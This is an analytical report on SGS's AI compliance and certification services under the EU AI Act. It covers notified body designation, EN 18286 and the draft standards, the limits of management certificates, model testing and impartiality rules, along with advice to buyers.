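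The mismatch may be left over from the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted the high-risk requirements to apply before the final dates if standards and other support were ready, so the requirements could have overlapped with an 18-month transition. The European Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead.

No official guidance on the final text appears to have settled the question. In its omnibus proposal, the European Commission planned guidelines on the competence and designation of AI assessors, which could answer it. Until then, a company that plans to launch imaging software after August 2028 should assume that the temporary power will have expired. It should also ask SGS Fimko whether and when SGS Fimko applied for an AI Act designation, and for which codes.

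### DEKRA and BSI

Two of SGS's competitors have announced a step towards designation for biometric AI. On 10 March 2026 the German testing group DEKRA (2026) said that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three types.

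DEKRA said it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems, which overstates what an accreditation allows. Neither company mentioned a designation, and the Netherlands could not have granted one at the time. The Dutch government published draft legislation to appoint notifying authorities only in April, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it as a draft in June. It is unconfirmed whether either company has since become a notified body under the AI Act.

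A provider of face recognition software therefore has more evidence of DEKRA's and BSI's competence than of SGS's, but it should check the Commission's list for all three before paying for a certificate. These accreditations cover only biometrics, so they don't give DEKRA or BSI an advantage over SGS in medical AI.

### Will there be enough notified bodies?

Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, warned the Commission in 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). It also worried about the cost of hiring specialists, especially if the authorities set very detailed qualification requirements. It suggested using the existing designation frameworks, since its members already certified medical devices containing AI under official supervision, and asked officials to consider compensation for the extra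 costs.

Team-NB had made a similar case that April. Its *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) proposed adding the AI Act's requirements to the software codes that medical notified bodies already hold. This would have spared Team-NB's members a second designation.

Austria's public health institute, GÖG (2026), surveyed 53 notified bodies designated under the MDR, the IVDR or both, and many of them may want to assess AI. But the Future of Life Institute found that by mid-June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had appointed both their notifying and their market surveillance authorities under the AI Act, which were due by 2 August 2025.

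The omnibus met part of Team-NB's request. The temporary power lets existing notified bodies start without an AI Act designation, although they must still apply for one. The new codes mean that each country doesn't have to create its own. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), the Commission put the codes in the omnibus so that they could be adopted quickly. Medical device manufacturers also got another year.

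Team-NB remained concerned after the European Parliament and Council reached a deal on the omnibus. It said that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for notified bodies to be designated and to assess the devices. Team-NB also expected the delay in harmonised standards to make each assessment more complex.

This timetable may be too pessimistic for SGS Fimko. Finland has had its notifying authorities since January 2026 and the codes have existed since July, so the company can apply before 2027. The first wave of assessments may also be smaller than Team-NB fears, since manufacturers can keep selling device types on the market before August 2028. But simpler paperwork won't increase the number of people who understand both medical devices and machine learning, and every notified body will be trying to hire them at the same time.

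Notified bodies also have a reason to hesitate before investing in an application. The European Commission confirmed in January 2026 that its medical device reform would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B. If that happens, the AI Act's rules on notified bodies will no longer apply to medical devices, and SGS Fimko could assess medical AI under its MDR and IVDR designations alone. If SGS Fimko waits for the outcome and the move doesn't happen, it could miss the January 2028 deadline.

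## What SGS's current AI services prove

SGS doesn't need a designation to sell its current AI services, which it markets as help with the AI Act. They range from an online questionnaire to audits that take months. None of them is a conformity assessment under the Act, but the results can help a provider prepare for one, and some may be useful evidence in it.

| Service | What SGS examines | What the customer receives | AI Act articles it helps with | What it can't replace |
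|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 assessment | Quality management procedures for AI | Findings on gaps | 17 | A notified body's audit, or any check of the AI system itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation governs its AI | Certificate | 9 and 17, in part | A quality management system that meets Article 17 |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 certification | How an organisation controls data quality | Certificate | 10, in part | An examination of the data sets behind a particular system |
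| Technical testing | A model and its data | Test protocol, report and evidence pack | 10, 13 and 15 | The full technical file and its assessment |
| AI Trust Check | The customer's own answers | Automatic report | Points to gaps under several articles | Any independent check |
| Gap analysis | Procedures or systems, compared with the rules | List of gaps, sometimes with advice | Depends on the contract | The work of closing the gaps |
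| Training | Nothing | Better-informed staff | 4 (AI literacy) | Evidence that the company applies what its staff learned |

### How EN 18286 gained legal effect

EN 18286 is a European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It covers how a provider manages data, tests its systems, controls suppliers, reports serious incidents and handles changes, according to SGS's *EN 18286* (2026).

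CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Later that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the "first harmonized European standard" for the Act, but it didn't yet give the presumption of conformity under Article 40 because its reference wasn't in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether a standard reflects the law. The reference appeared in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, so a company that adopted the standard in August couldn't yet rely on the presumption.

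The presumption shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts a provider's compliance, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to those requirements.

That annex deserves a close reading for EN 18286. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption of conformity in Article 40 as applying to AI systems and to Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC still presents the standard as a way to meet Article 17. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) more cautiously calls certification to it "one potential avenue for presumed conformity".

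A provider gains the presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, whether or not it pays anyone to check. An SGS assessment can help by revealing mistakes in how the provider applies the standard. In July, SGS offered training, gap assessments and pre-assessments for EN 18286, but listed certification only for the two ISO/IEC standards. A customer who wants an EN 18286 certificate should ask whether SGS now issues one and which accreditation body oversees that work.

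### The standards still missing

In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026. At that point EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the rest were still in development. The table lists the main ones by their titles in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

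| Standard | Subject | Related AI Act article | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | In the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft |
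| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft |

SGS offers readiness reviews against "other harmonized standards" and gives prEN 18228 and prEN 18282 as examples. The "pr" prefix marks both as drafts, so neither is a harmonized standard yet. A review against a draft can save time later, but it can also go out of date if the final text changes.

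A maker of face recognition software can't avoid using a notified body by applying EN 18286 alone, because the standards for the system itself, such as those on data quality and accuracy, are still in draft.

### Why a management certificate doesn't cover the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires companies that develop or use AI to manage risks, apply controls and assess the impact of their systems. SGS recommends it as a first step towards EN 18286. However, the European Commission says the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned" with the quality management system required by Article 17 of the AI Act, so it requested a separate standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, even with Article 17.

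ISO/IEC 5259-3 covers how an organisation manages the quality of data for analytics and machine learning. This overlaps with Article 10, which sets requirements for training, validation and testing data. But Article 10 applies to the data used to develop a specific high-risk system, and a company with good general procedures can still choose the wrong data for one product.

AI Clearing, a company whose software monitors progress on construction sites, holds both certificates. SGS presented the first in October 2023, based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 (SGS, 2023). The audit took six months, according to an SGS case study. SGS announced the second in November 2025 as the world's first certificate for ISO/IEC 5259-3 (SGS, 2025).

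For the data certificate, SGS reviewed how AI Clearing acquires and labels data, which quality metrics it uses, whether it can trace its data sets and how it builds data quality into model development. In a press release that December, SGS (2025) describes this audit in some detail but doesn't mention any test of how often the software misjudges the state of a building site. SGS nevertheless says that the two standards help AI Clearing deliver products that are "technically robust" and "ethically and operationally sound". An audit of procedures can't establish that the products have these qualities.

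AI Clearing also ran more than 5,000 machine learning iterations in 2023, or about 14 a day. SGS doesn't define an iteration, but no auditor could check every new version of a model at that pace. An auditor can instead check whether the company has a sensible way to decide which versions to release.

AI Clearing probably doesn't need a conformity assessment, because monitoring construction progress isn't one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The maker of lung tumour software does need one, but a management certificate is relevant mainly to the audit of its quality system. If the software misses cancers in older women, it won't conform, even if the manufacturer's document control is excellent.

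Accreditation doesn't close this gap, because it covers the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency, according to UKAS, Britain's accreditation service. SGS (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body, in April 2025, about 18 months after AI Clearing's first certificate. SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* also lists an accreditation from Singapore. The December 2025 release mentions no accreditation for ISO/IEC 5259-3, so a buyer should check which accreditor's mark, if any, appears on each certificate.

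### What the technical tests measure

SGS's technical tests are closer to what a notified body would assess, because they examine a particular model. SGS offers these tests for chatbots, computer vision, recommendation engines and other neural networks.

SGS tests ordinary performance, and it tests robustness with rare cases, altered inputs and data that differ from the training data. Its security tests for language models include jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's rules, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model processes. To test privacy, SGS checks for leaks of personal information and for ways to infer facts about people in the training data. It tests for bias by comparing results across groups of people. It also tests whether explanations of the model's decisions are relevant and arrive in time to be useful.

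The customer receives a test protocol, a report with "reproducible metrics" and an evidence pack that links the results to requirements and identifies gaps. These documents could support a technical file, although a notified body can still ask for more tests or run its own.

SGS's service page doesn't list the test methods, data sets, number of trials or pass marks. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because a tumour detector and a film recommender need different pass marks, and developers could train a model to resist a published list of jailbreaks without making it much safer. The AI Act doesn't set a general pass mark either, since Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But without these details, an outsider can't tell how demanding SGS's tests are or compare them with another laboratory's.

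Suppose the tumour software finds 940 of the 1,000 tumours in a test (94%), but only 30 of the 50 in women over 75 (60%). The software would pass a test that required 90% overall but fail one that required 90% in every group, and "tested for bias by SGS" could describe either test.

A customer should therefore agree on the groups, metrics and pass marks before testing starts, and ask who proposed them and which published standards SGS will use. The European standards on bias, cybersecurity and computer vision are still drafts, but Luxembourg's data sheet lists international standards on neural network robustness, unwanted bias and explainability.

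### Self-assessment, gap analysis and training

The AI Trust Check takes 15 to 30 minutes. SGS (2025) asks about the system's data and autonomy, and about the company's oversight, incident management and suppliers. The company instantly gets a report on its "maturity", with recommendations and suggested SGS services to buy, and a sales representative may follow up. SGS lists "demonstrate trust and market leadership" among the benefits. But no one has checked the answers when the report appears, so a company that wrongly believes it logs every incident will get a better report than it deserves. The tool may be a reasonable way to start an internal discussion, but its report isn't evidence for the company's customers or regulators.

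In a gap analysis, SGS staff compare a company's practices with a standard or law. This is more reliable because an outsider examines the practices, but the result is a list of work to do. Training is similarly limited. A certificate shows that someone attended or passed a course, but the training may not have improved the company's AI system.

### Can SGS advise and certify the same customer?

SGS's *EU Unveils Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) offers "gap analysis and advisory", including "hands-on support to close compliance gaps". If an SGS company becomes a notified body under the AI Act, these services could conflict with Article 31's restriction on consultancy. An assessor is unlikely to be a harsh critic of procedures it helped to write, a danger that Bureau Veritas, another certification group, calls "self-review".

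Article 31(5) doesn't mention sister companies, so a separate SGS company could probably sell advice without breaking that rule. The notified body would still have to show its notifying authority that the advice doesn't influence its decisions, which would be difficult if the two companies shared managers or assessors.

The rules for medical AI are stricter. Annex VII of the MDR also bars a notified body from having links with an organisation that provides consultancy to manufacturers on the devices or processes under assessment. When a notified body is part of a larger organisation, the independence rules apply to that organisation too. If another SGS company designed the data checks for the tumour software, SGS Fimko might have to refuse the assessment, even if none of its own staff had been involved. General training is allowed if it isn't specific to a client.

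ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, bars a certifier from offering management system consultancy and treats advice from a related company as a significant threat to impartiality. One recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying the client. A certifier can generally point out a gap, but telling the client how to fill it may count as consultancy.

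SGS has published several statements about impartiality, but they concern other parts of its business. In Malaysia, SGS's *Statement of Impartiality* argues that related businesses can't influence certification because they have different managers and staff. SGS (2024) says that its product-testing division regularly assesses conflicts of interest and trains employees to avoid them. SGS's *Supply Chain Services Statement of Impartiality* is the most candid, recognising that being paid by the companies SGS audits can put its impartiality at risk. These policies are sensible, but they don't settle whether SGS Fimko could assess an AI system after a sister company had advised on it.

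AI Clearing's chief executive praised the data quality audit as "a collaborative process that helped us strengthen our systems". This may only mean that the audit's findings were useful. If the auditors also suggested solutions, that would be concerning.

Before buying both services, a customer should ask which legal entity and which people would provide each, and whether the first contract covers only findings or also solutions. The customer should then describe the planned advice to SGS Fimko and get written confirmation that SGS Fimko could still accept the application. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to hire an adviser from another company. Cedars Digital (2026), a software company in Singapore, took advice from Deloitte and got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from SGS.

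### Mistakes a buyer can make

An ISO/IEC certificate does not prove that a product conforms to the AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate names an organisation and a standard, not an AI system. For a high-risk system, the buyer should ask for the provider's EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and, if a notified body was involved, gives that body's name, number and certificate. If a provider assessed its recruitment tool alone, it is normal for the tool to have a declaration but no notified body certificate.

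Even a genuine management certificate may not cover the part of the company that develops the product. A large supplier might have its research office in Warsaw certified but develop the product in another city. The certificate's scope statement lists the activities and sites covered, and the buyer can ask SGS to confirm that the certificate is still valid.

Test reports can go out of date quickly. If SGS tested version 3.1 of a chatbot in March and the supplier replaced the underlying model in June, the March results may no longer apply. The buyer should compare the version in the report with the one on sale and ask the supplier what has changed since the test.

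A supplier may also claim that its product "meets the harmonised AI standards". The buyer should ask for the standard numbers and look them up in the Official Journal. If only EN 18286 is listed there, the claim concerns the supplier's quality management, and the buyer still needs evidence of the product's accuracy, security and treatment of different groups.
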